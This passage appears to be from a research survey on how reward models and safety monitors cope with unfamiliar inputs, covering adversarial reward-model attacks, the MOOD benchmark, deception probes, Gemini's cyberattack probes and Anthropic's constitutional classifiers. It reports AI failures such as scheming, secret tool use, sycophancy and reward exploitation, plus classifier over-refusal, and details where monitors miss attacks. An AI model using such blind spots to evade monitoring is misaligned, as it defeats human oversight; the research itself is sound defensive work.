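with λ between 8 and 12, and r₁ must stay above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. A high value means that the two reward models disagree strongly and that the second gives the response a very low score. Adv-RM assumes that such a response is bad and adds a training pair that ranks an ordinary response above it.

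One 27-billion-parameter reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. For a question about ocean animals, a corrected preference pair would rank "Dolphin and shark" above the question repeated several times. A 70-billion-parameter reward model accepted gibberish in the middle of long responses, and a 340-billion-parameter model gave high scores to text without punctuation.

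Adv-RM needs no new human labels, so its assumption that these responses are bad matters a great deal. Bukharin and colleagues tested it with four annotators, who judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. They also used two language models as judges. The table shows how often each judge ranked the attacking response below the ordinary one:

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
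|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27B) | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron (70B) | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron (340B) | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For the two larger reward models, about a fifth of the pairs would therefore have had a wrong or doubtful label. The middle row also gives reason to be cautious about checking labels with a language model, since Llama 405B's judgments matched the assumption far less often than people's did.

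For the training experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added around 1,000 of the new pairs to the training data, retrained the model, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. This is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks, because they tested the model with the same method that had produced the added pairs.

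They then trained new policies on the reward models' scores. These policies were not instructed to find the attacks in the training data and could exploit other errors. With Adv-RM, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with standard training. Training was also more stable than with RRM or the average score of several reward models. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark of fixed transformations, although language models and another reward model judged the results.

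Adv-RM mainly protected against a later decline in policy quality. In a synthetic experiment where a large reward model stood in for human preferences, it only slightly improved the best policy, so a developer who can tell when to stop training would gain little. Accuracy on RewardBench was also nearly the same (84.0% compared with 83.3%).

Adv-RM took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary training of a reward model and a policy. Policies did best when the reward model's training data included about 1,000 adversarial responses, and worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that these responses resemble one another, so training on many of them causes overfitting. Adv-RM's search also misses any response that both reward models overrate.

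### Giving difficult pairs more weight

Developers can also prepare for a shift without creating new data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model for the worst distribution within a chosen total variation distance ρ of the training data:

minimise over r̂ ( maximum over D within distance ρ of ( average loss of r̂ on D ) ).

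The set of permitted distributions is called a ball, and ρ is its size. In practice, for each small batch of training pairs, the algorithm moves weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. In a batch of ten equally weighted pairs, each starts at 10%. If ρ is 0.2, the algorithm reduces the weights of the two lowest-loss pairs to zero and raises the weight of the highest-loss pair to 30%. It then updates the reward model using these weights.

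Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges to the best solution when the score is linear in fixed features. They tested it on language models, which don't satisfy that condition. They trained on 400,000 pairs from a collection of public preference datasets and measured average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Ball size ρ | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.3% | 79.3% |
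| 0.1 | 72.7% | 77.6% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 78.8% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 69.1% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% | 66.8% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 63.2% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 66.4% |

A ball size of 0.2 was best for Gemma-2B, but its advantage of 0.6 points is about as large as the standard error of either average. Standard training was best for Mistral-7B. The most promising result was on Gemma-2B's reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 66.8% (standard error 1.8 points) to 71.4% (standard error 1.6 points).

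Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline above 0.2 to the very large set of shifts the reward model then has to handle. Mislabelled pairs may also contribute. At ρ = 1, the algorithm gives all the weight to the hardest pair in each batch, and a mislabelled pair will often be the hardest for a good reward model.

The size of the decline is uncertain. Gemma-2B's averages come from five training runs, and their standard error grew from 0.4 points with standard training to 8.7 at ρ = 1. Another table in the paper, which reports one result per setting, shows no decline, with 73.4% at ρ = 1. Large balls may therefore make training unstable, causing some runs to fail while others do well.

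RewardBench differs from the training data, but the researchers did not measure by how much, so the shift may or may not have been within the ball. The labels are less of a concern than in the other experiments because the method only reweights existing pairs and doesn't rewrite them. For the same reason, it can't prepare a reward model for kinds of input that are missing from the training data, even though the ball in theory includes distributions with entirely new inputs.

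The evidence on policies is weak. Mandal and colleagues used the same ball size to train both the reward model and the policy, so the results don't isolate the reward model's contribution. They measured how often a policy gave the better RewardBench response a higher probability than the worse one. In single runs, this was 48.7% with standard training, 52.3% at ρ = 0.1 and 50.0% at ρ = 0.2. This measure is also indirect, because a policy can rank two existing responses correctly and still write a bad one.

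### Shifts outside the list

In reWordBench, each transformed pair can be compared with its original, so researchers can attribute a change in ranking to the transformation. Similarly, comparing reward models that differ only in their training method shows the method's effect, apart from random variation between runs. But the results apply only to the 28 transformations tested, which don't include rewriting a response in another dialect or translating it into another language. Mire and colleagues and LeVine and colleagues found that such changes make reward models less accurate.

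Crome was the most accurate on 21 of 23 transformations. If those 23 were a random sample of all the transformations that occur when a reward model is in use, developers could be 95% confident that Crome would be the most accurate on at least 75% of all such transformations. But Wu and colleagues took most of the 23 from earlier research and chose ones that a program could apply automatically. Nobody knows how well such a list represents the inputs in use.

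Errors also differ between reward models. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so a fixed list can miss the worst errors of the model a developer uses. Researchers could get better evidence by leaving whole families of transformations out of training, for example by training on changes to prose and testing on changes to code. Training a policy on the scores goes further, because it can expose errors that nobody listed. But it tests only the errors that policy reaches, and a different policy, or the same one trained for more steps, may expose others.

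## Controlled experiments on monitors

Most tests of reward models use reworded versions of familiar tasks. Feng and colleagues built a harder benchmark for monitors, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), by leaving whole kinds of failure out of the training data. They trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset because existing guard models have already been trained on vast safety datasets. Finding several failures that were new to all of those models would be a research project in itself, and developers would probably add those failures to the next generation's training data.

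### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

The training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. A language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the actual harm, and this score determined whether a conversation counted as safe or unsafe. The table lists the failures the researchers left out and gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model.

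| Failure | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by a cipher, a role-play or similar | 46.3% |
| Missing tools | Invents a tool or hides that a tool call failed | 0.6% |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly calls a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 2.8% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 37.1% |
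| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards self-damaging actions | 82.7% |

Average recall on the seven unseen types is 31.3%. The paper's average of 38.8% is higher because it includes the 90.8% recall on familiar unsafe conversations.

Larger models did somewhat better. Among guard models built on Qwen2.5, average recall on the unseen types rose from 21.5% at 1.5 billion parameters to 28.5% at 32 billion. But none of the six guard models detected any examples of insecure code.

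To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to search samples of the training data for them. It flagged matches in 0.3% to 2.9% of conversations for six of the types and 7.8% for controlling behaviour. They attributed most of these matches to the judge's mistakes. But controlling behaviour also had the highest recall, so some of it may have been in the training data. The base models' pretraining data probably included descriptions of many of these failures too, which makes the low recall more striking.

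### Testing whether variety helps

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, so too little variety in that set might explain the poor results. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the seven failure types into the training data.

The researchers tested each of the seven types in turn. When scheming was the type under test, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other six types, and set every threshold at a 1% false positive rate. The pooled recall is the share of scheming conversations flagged by at least one of these models. The researchers then trained one combined monitor on the original data plus all of those six types, and measured its recall on scheming.

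The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column covers all six base models.

| Type under test | Pool of six monitors | Combined monitor | Base models on which the combined monitor did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% | 1 |
| Missing tools | 28.4% | 30.7% | 2 |
| Hidden tool use | 23.5% | 40.7% | 4 |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4 |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% | 6 |
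| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% | 2 |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% | 0 |

Comparing the combined monitor with the original one would have been misleading about the benefit of variety. Recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 30.7%, but a monitor exposed to only one extra type, hidden tool use, reached 28.4%, because both types involve deception about tool calls. The pool includes that monitor, so it already benefits from any similarity between types. If the combined monitor beats the pool, it has caught conversations that none of the separate monitors could.

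The combined monitor gained 5 to 34 points on scheming with every base model. On hidden tool use, it gained 15 to 17 points with the three Gemma models but little or nothing with the Qwen models. Elsewhere, the gains were small or inconsistent. Adding insecure code as the only extra data lowered the 9B model's recall on scheming from 37.1% to 30.7%.

The comparison favours the pool by allowing it more false positives. Each of its six monitors flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the combined monitor flags only 1%. Feng and colleagues don't report the pool's actual rate. A small deficit for the combined monitor, such as 88.5% against 90.7%, is therefore not evidence that variety hurts performance.

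The comparison favours the combined monitor in another respect, because it trains on more data. With scheming held out, it gets 9,229 extra conversations, compared with at most 2,203 for any monitor in the pool. Some of its gains could come from the quantity of data instead of the variety.

### Variety or quantity

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, varied the two separately. They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, using 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, or "families". In one family, a user asks the assistant whether its previous answer was accurate, and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely.

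The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent performs an ordinary task for a user and, in half of the episodes, also has a secret harmful side task. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question about whether it had done anything the user had not requested, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "no" and "yes". If the agent has been working on the side task, "no" is a lie, so the question turns sabotage, which is absent from the training data, into the kind of failure the probe was trained to detect.

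The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 6,000 training transcripts, using several families instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.049. With 15,000 transcripts, the number of families changed it by at most 0.015, and with 39,000 by at most 0.005. With all 28 families, increasing the number of transcripts from 39,000 to 153,000 raised AUROC for all 12 combinations of agent and probe design, but by 0.01 or less for ten of them.

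These results suggest that variety soon brings diminishing returns, but not that developers can do without it. No family had more than 7,522 usable transcripts, so at 39,000 transcripts the researchers could compare only 14 families with 28. Also, all the families concern false statements, so the experiment can't show what happens when developers add a different kind of failure.

Monitors with similar AUROCs can also differ greatly in recall. In BashArena, a similar test with system administration tasks, one of the probes had an AUROC of 0.980, and the language model Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the agent's actions as text, had 0.976. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 73% of the steps that counted as sabotage and the language model caught 35%. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on harmless steps from BashArena, whereas MOOD sets its thresholds on familiar conversations,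 as developers must if they have no harmless examples from the new setting.

The probes also worked on lies that nobody could recognise from the text alone. The researchers questioned eight fine-tuned models about hidden goals that the models had learned to deny. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, but only 0.63 on one. Simply comparing the questioned model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

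### New styles of a known failure

Variety helps more reliably when the failure is familiar and only its presentation changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had four Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, each answer 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to give false answers. Kumar trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of answer apart from the activations at the last token. On new questions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

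Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as talking like a pirate, a small child or a robot. Across eight styles, the average AUROC of the same probes was 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for 4B, 0.61 for 12B and 0.49 for 27B, which is no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probes learned from plain answers.

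For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar then added answers in four styles (pirate, academic, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. These are the results for the 27B model:

| Unseen style | Plain training data | Plain data and four styles |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.793 | 0.932 |
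| Average | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The 4B model's average rose similarly, from 0.916 to 0.979. According to the paper, these results show that narrow training data caused the 27B probe's drop to 0.49. But that probe read layer 27, whereas both probes in the table read layer 34, where plain training data already gave 0.921. Most of the recovery therefore came from the change of layer. Varied data may still have helped indirectly, because a developer who tests only plain answers has no reason to prefer layer 34.

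Even an AUROC of 0.932 on sarcastic answers would correspond to a recall of only about 41% at a 1% false positive rate if the scores of honest and deceptive answers were normally distributed with equal spread.

Other experiments support the main result. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes trained to recognise high-stakes situations in one language, length, tone or prompt style and tested on others. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), researchers removed four randomly chosen risk topics from a guard model's training data. The model did about as well on three of the four as it did when trained on the full data, though it had still seen harmful requests on other topics.

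Augmentation can also change an example's label while keeping its style. *SafetyPairs* (2025) introduces pairs of images that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe. Adding the safe versions to the training data improved small image classifiers when there were few other examples.

### Why new kinds of failure are harder

In the theorems' terms, a style is a transformation that leaves the label unchanged, since a lie told in pirate slang is still a lie. The training data already contains lies, and examples in a few styles teach the probe to ignore features unrelated to lying. These features overlap between styles, so training on four styles can help the probe detect lies in a fifth.

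To detect a new kind of failure, a monitor needs information that the labels may not contain. MOOD's original training data doesn't show that hiding a failed tool call is wrong, because every tool call in it succeeds.

Kumar found the same difficulty between kinds of deception. The 27B model's probe for false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.46 on role-played deception. On answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, the probe's AUROC was 0.15, so it usually gave honest answers the higher deception score. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the other kind of deception did not improve the average result. But these tests used only plain training data, so they don't rule out some benefit from adding styles to that data.

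It is also unclear what the probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the answers labelled "deceptive", the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. For the 4B and 27B models, the probes flagged these answers as reliably as actual lies. They may therefore detect the instruction rather than the lie, in which case they could miss a model that lies without being told to.

### Measuring how far examples carry over

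A new style and a new kind of failure differ in degree. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this difference for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of conversation. High-stakes conversations, for example, included medical transcripts and records of tool use.

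For each concept, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the others. In a separate test, the training set contained every kind except the one under test, and Checkervarty compared the gain in AUROC with the gain from the full set. The table gives medians for generated conversations, then for real ones:

| Concept | AUROC on other kinds | Share of the gain without the tested kind |
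|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 / 0.87 | 95% / 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 / 0.75 | 90% / 76% |
| Following instructions | 0.80 / 0.59 | about 67% / 51% |

When all the examples were of a single kind, the three concepts were about equally easy to learn, and 7 to 17 examples were typically enough to reach half of the possible gain. With mixed data, the median number needed was 22 for each of the first two concepts but 164 for following instructions, because most of the instruction-following examples were of little use for any given kind.

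Developers can estimate this effect before they know what traffic to expect. They write down the K kinds of conversation they can think of, generate some examples of each, and measure the AUROC T of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. A mixed dataset then needs roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a dataset of a single kind. If T is 1, examples carry over perfectly and R is 1. If T is 0.5, they don't carry over at all and R is K. For real conversations about following instructions, K is 6 and T is 0.59, which gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. On most of the test sets, the formula was within a factor of two of the measured value. With only three concepts, nobody knows how well it works for others, and it can't cover kinds of conversation that developers fail to list.

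These findings may explain part of the pattern in MOOD. The original guard model already caught almost half of the jailbreaks because a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, and the training data includes harmful requests. To recognise deception about a failed tool call, a monitor has to compare the reply with the tool's output, much as it has to compare a reply with the user's instruction. Examples of other failures do little to teach that comparison. The findings don't explain why variety in the training data helped so much with scheming. The scheming conversations include reasoning in which the assistant states its harmful aims, and a monitor trained on several kinds of bad intent may recognise those aims more easily.

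If training on examples of one kind of failure does little to help a monitor detect others, developers could train a separate monitor for each kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends this for deception, based on a study of 2,000 probes. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data did. However, using several monitors increases the total number of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues also got good results from single probes with broad training data, so it is not settled whether separate probes are better.

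Training on more varied inputs can't correct errors that arise because datasets define their labels differently. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained probes on WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and tested them on other datasets. The probes caught most of the unsafe requests but also flagged many that the new datasets counted as safe. The paper attributes these false positives mainly to different definitions of harm. Developers whose definition differs from the training dataset's need examples labelled by their own.

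### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

Because variety didn't reliably prepare guard models for new failures, Feng and colleagues added out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is, not whether it is safe. They tested two main kinds.

The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned to predict the safe training conversations. If it gives the tokens of a new conversation low probabilities, the conversation has a high perplexity and probably differs from the training data. Flattery makes many tokens less probable, so the detector detects it. When an assistant lies about a failed tool call, only a few tokens are improbable. For example, if 490 tokens in a 500-token conversation have a surprise (negative log probability) of 2 and the other ten have a surprise of 8, the average is only 2.12.

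The other detector uses the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token. Let h be these activations for a new conversation, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the activations for safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis distance is

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

The distance measures how far h is from the mean, relative to the usual variation in each direction. If one feature usually varies by 1 and an unrelated feature by 10, a deviation of 5 contributes a distance of 5 in the first direction but only 0.5 in the second.

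The researchers add λ times the detector's score to the guard model's score. They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tune it on the failures being tested. The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B, again at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations. The last row shows how many harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili each monitor flagged.

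| | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
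| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless Swahili flagged | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Both detectors together raised recall from 38.8% to 45.7% by the paper's own average, which includes familiar conversations. They helped most with jailbreaks and least with the failures that the guard model almost always missed. The gain also depended on the base model. With both detectors, the smallest Qwen monitor slightly outperformed a guard model 20 times its size, but on Gemma 2 27B the detectors added only 0.4 points to the average over the unseen types.

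Developers could get a similar gain by accepting more false alarms. At a 2% false positive rate, the paper's average recall for the 9B guard model alone was 44.1%, nearly as high as for both detectors together at 1%. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised recall to 56.3% at the 2% rate, but by only about one percentage point at 0.5%.

Feng and colleagues trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of their scores, expecting the models to disagree about unfamiliar conversations. But the scores were highly correlated, and recall on the unseen types fell slightly, to 29.5%.

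The Swahili result shows that treating unfamiliar conversations as suspicious can cause more false alarms. If 5% of safe traffic were in Swahili and the rest resembled the training data, the monitor with the Mahalanobis detector would flag 5.9% of safe traffic instead of 1%. A conformal threshold would have the same problem if its calibration data contained no Swahili.

The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines μ and Σ. The detector's false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed the same. This fix needs little data, but 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%, and developers would have to repeat the fix for each kind of harmless traffic that the detector flags as unusual. Feng and colleagues tested only safe Swahili conversations, but unsafe ones would presumably also look less unusual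 after the change, so catching them would depend more on the guard model.

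## Evidence from deployed systems

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of evaluators they run on user traffic or use to train their products. These accounts include facts that benchmarks lack, such as the share of ordinary traffic a monitor flags and the computing power it needs. They contain much less about the unsafe conversations the monitors miss.

### Training on short prompts and testing on long ones

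Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on some kinds of input, chose the alarm threshold on fewer, and tested on more:

| Kind of input | Training | Validation (threshold) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks and ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | yes | no | yes |
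| Multi-turn conversations, harmful and harmless | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, harmful and harmless | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks and adaptively rewritten requests | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one set, and even the kinds of prompt that the sets share differ between them. For example, the ordinary short prompts in the test set are all coding requests, while the validation set has none. The paper lists 3,175 training examples, of which only 41 are multi-turn attacks.

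The researchers left long prompts out of the training data because of their cost. Short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts average more than 900,000. Training a probe requires the activations for every token, and the activations for a full set of long prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory. When the researchers built a special data pipeline to train on long prompts, training cost 22 times as much.

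The table shows how several probes did, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a comparison:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
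| Attention probe with a maximum over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A developer who tested the standard attention probe only on short prompts would have had no sign that it missed seven out of eight long attacks.

### Building in the invariance

The standard attention probe gives each token a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the scores. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of a harmless token. In a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the request has 91% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it has only 5%, so the harmless text determines the result.

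The redesigned probe computes the same kind of weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and returns the highest result. Adding harmless text creates more windows, but it can't lower a maximum:

max(s₁, …, s_n, s_(n+1), …, s_m) ≥ max(s₁, …, s_n).

A probe trained with data augmentation could still fail on prompts longer than any in its training data, as in Montasser and colleagues' example of shifts along the number line. Taking the maximum of the token scores gives the probe the property at every length without long training examples. In practice the property holds only approximately, because a token's activations also depend on the text before it, so an earlier passage can change the request's scores.

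The inequality limits only misses, not false alarms. A 900,000-token prompt has almost as many windows, and if each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe would flag 59% of harmless prompts of that length. Averaging over 10 tokens keeps one token with an unusually high score from triggering an alarm. This probably explains why the windowed probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts while the version without windows flagged 44%.

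The remaining difference in the share of long attacks missed, 3.0% versus 1.3%, could be due to chance. After the researchers removed requests that also appeared in the training data, at most 436 long attacks were left, and many of these may be the same request placed at different points in a long prompt. All the long prompts are also synthetic, made by combining short requests with public code, so real long prompts could be easier or harder.

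The redesigned probe could be trained without long prompts, but the researchers had to know that length was the problem. They also picked this probe for further study after seeing the test results. In a separate experiment, they tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It too arrived at designs that take a maximum over tokens, but its feedback included some long prompts. Developers could not have built in an invariance for most of MOOD's new kinds of failure, because the label in those cases depends on something that the training data did not cover.

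Error rates also depend on how heavily developers weight false alarms against misses. The researchers gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 10 times the weight of a miss, down from 50 times in an earlier version. With the higher weight, the windowed probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 10.0% of long ones instead of 3.0%. This change in the threshold more than tripled the misses on long attacks, a larger effect than the choice between the redesigned probe and 22 times the training cost.

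### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade combines a cheap evaluator with an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. Below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as safe, and above the upper one, it flags the prompt. For scores in between, it asks Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a share f of prompts falls in between, the average cost per prompt is

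cost of the probe + f × cost of the larger model.

The probe reuses activations that Gemini has already computed, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Nearly all of the cascade's cost therefore comes from the fraction of prompts sent to Flash, f. According to the paper, a cascade can have a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which corresponds to an f of about 2% if all prompts cost the same. For the cascade with the lowest error, the paper gives an f of 8% in the main text and 3% in an appendix.

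Sending still more prompts to Flash increased the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. But the confidence intervals of most of the systems overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for better accuracy.

A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 unsafe prompts, the probe flags 80, passes 5 as safe and refers 15, of which the larger model catches 12. The cascade misses 8 prompts, and would still miss 5 if the larger model were perfect. A new kind of attack that the probe scores as clearly safe would never reach the larger model.

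The probes still often missed adaptively rewritten requests, and Kramár and colleagues claim no significant gain on them. Google used their findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but the paper's error rates all come from test sets, not live use.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more about live traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. To produce training data for the monitors, a language model without safety training writes requests of every kind on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Developers can therefore cover a new topic by adding a line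 to the list.

The developers then augment these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, sometimes in combination. They also use a language model to generate new attacks and add harmless conversations to limit false positives. In a test that used a quarter of the training data, adding more kinds of transformation generally increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. This agrees with the controlled experiments, where variety helped most when the failure stayed the same and only its presentation changed.

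With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of synthetic attacks, compared with 14% without them. The test included 5,681 prompts that used transformations absent from the training data. The result may be slightly optimistic because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own attack dataset, within limits on false alarms.

In more than 3,000 hours of testing, no outside tester found a universal jailbreak (a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject) for a prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this was weak evidence about any system that people would want to use. A later version focused on chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and added 23.7% to the cost of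 running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, notes that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public and counted 339 serious participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The synthetic tests had measured average performance over a fixed set of attacks, whereas the participants could keep searching and had an automatic grader that showed when they had succeeded. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have no such grader, and that it could update the classifiers during a real attack.

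### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of the system. The original judged prompts and answers separately, and further testing revealed attacks that exploited this. The new classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. To reduce compute, the developers added a cascade whose first stage was initially a small language model and later a probe. The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, then combines that classifier's score with the probe's.

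The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

| System | Added computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, prompts and answers judged separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
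| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a remaining overhead of about 1% of the compute used to run the model.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate from 2025. In the new paper's table, the original design refuses 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third, and two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the system was right to flag, so the false alarm rate could be lower.

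The evidence on robustness is weaker. If the original and final systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final one accounted for at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities, given the number of attempts on each. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the developers changed the questions and rewards between rounds, so the comparison isn't exact. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for either version with a cascade, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the version with two language models, using substantial effort and automated tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar pattern across developers. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although the expert time needed to find them has risen for some models and kinds of request.

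Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that using more did not help. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly found diminishing returns from larger and more varied datasets. Combining the probe with a text classifier caught more attacks than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's. Feng and colleagues found no benefit from combining their five guard models, because the models' scores were so similar. Developers may therefore get more from adding an evaluator that uses different information than from adding another copy trained on the same text.

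Anthropic accepted more false alarms for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from 2026, by widening the "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. A weaker model answers many of the blocked requests, so false alarms disrupt users less. Cautious classifiers can also make a model harder for outsiders to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a news report, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

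### A reward signal that favoured flattery

OpenAI's failed update to GPT-4o involved training signals rather than a monitor. The update, released in late April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

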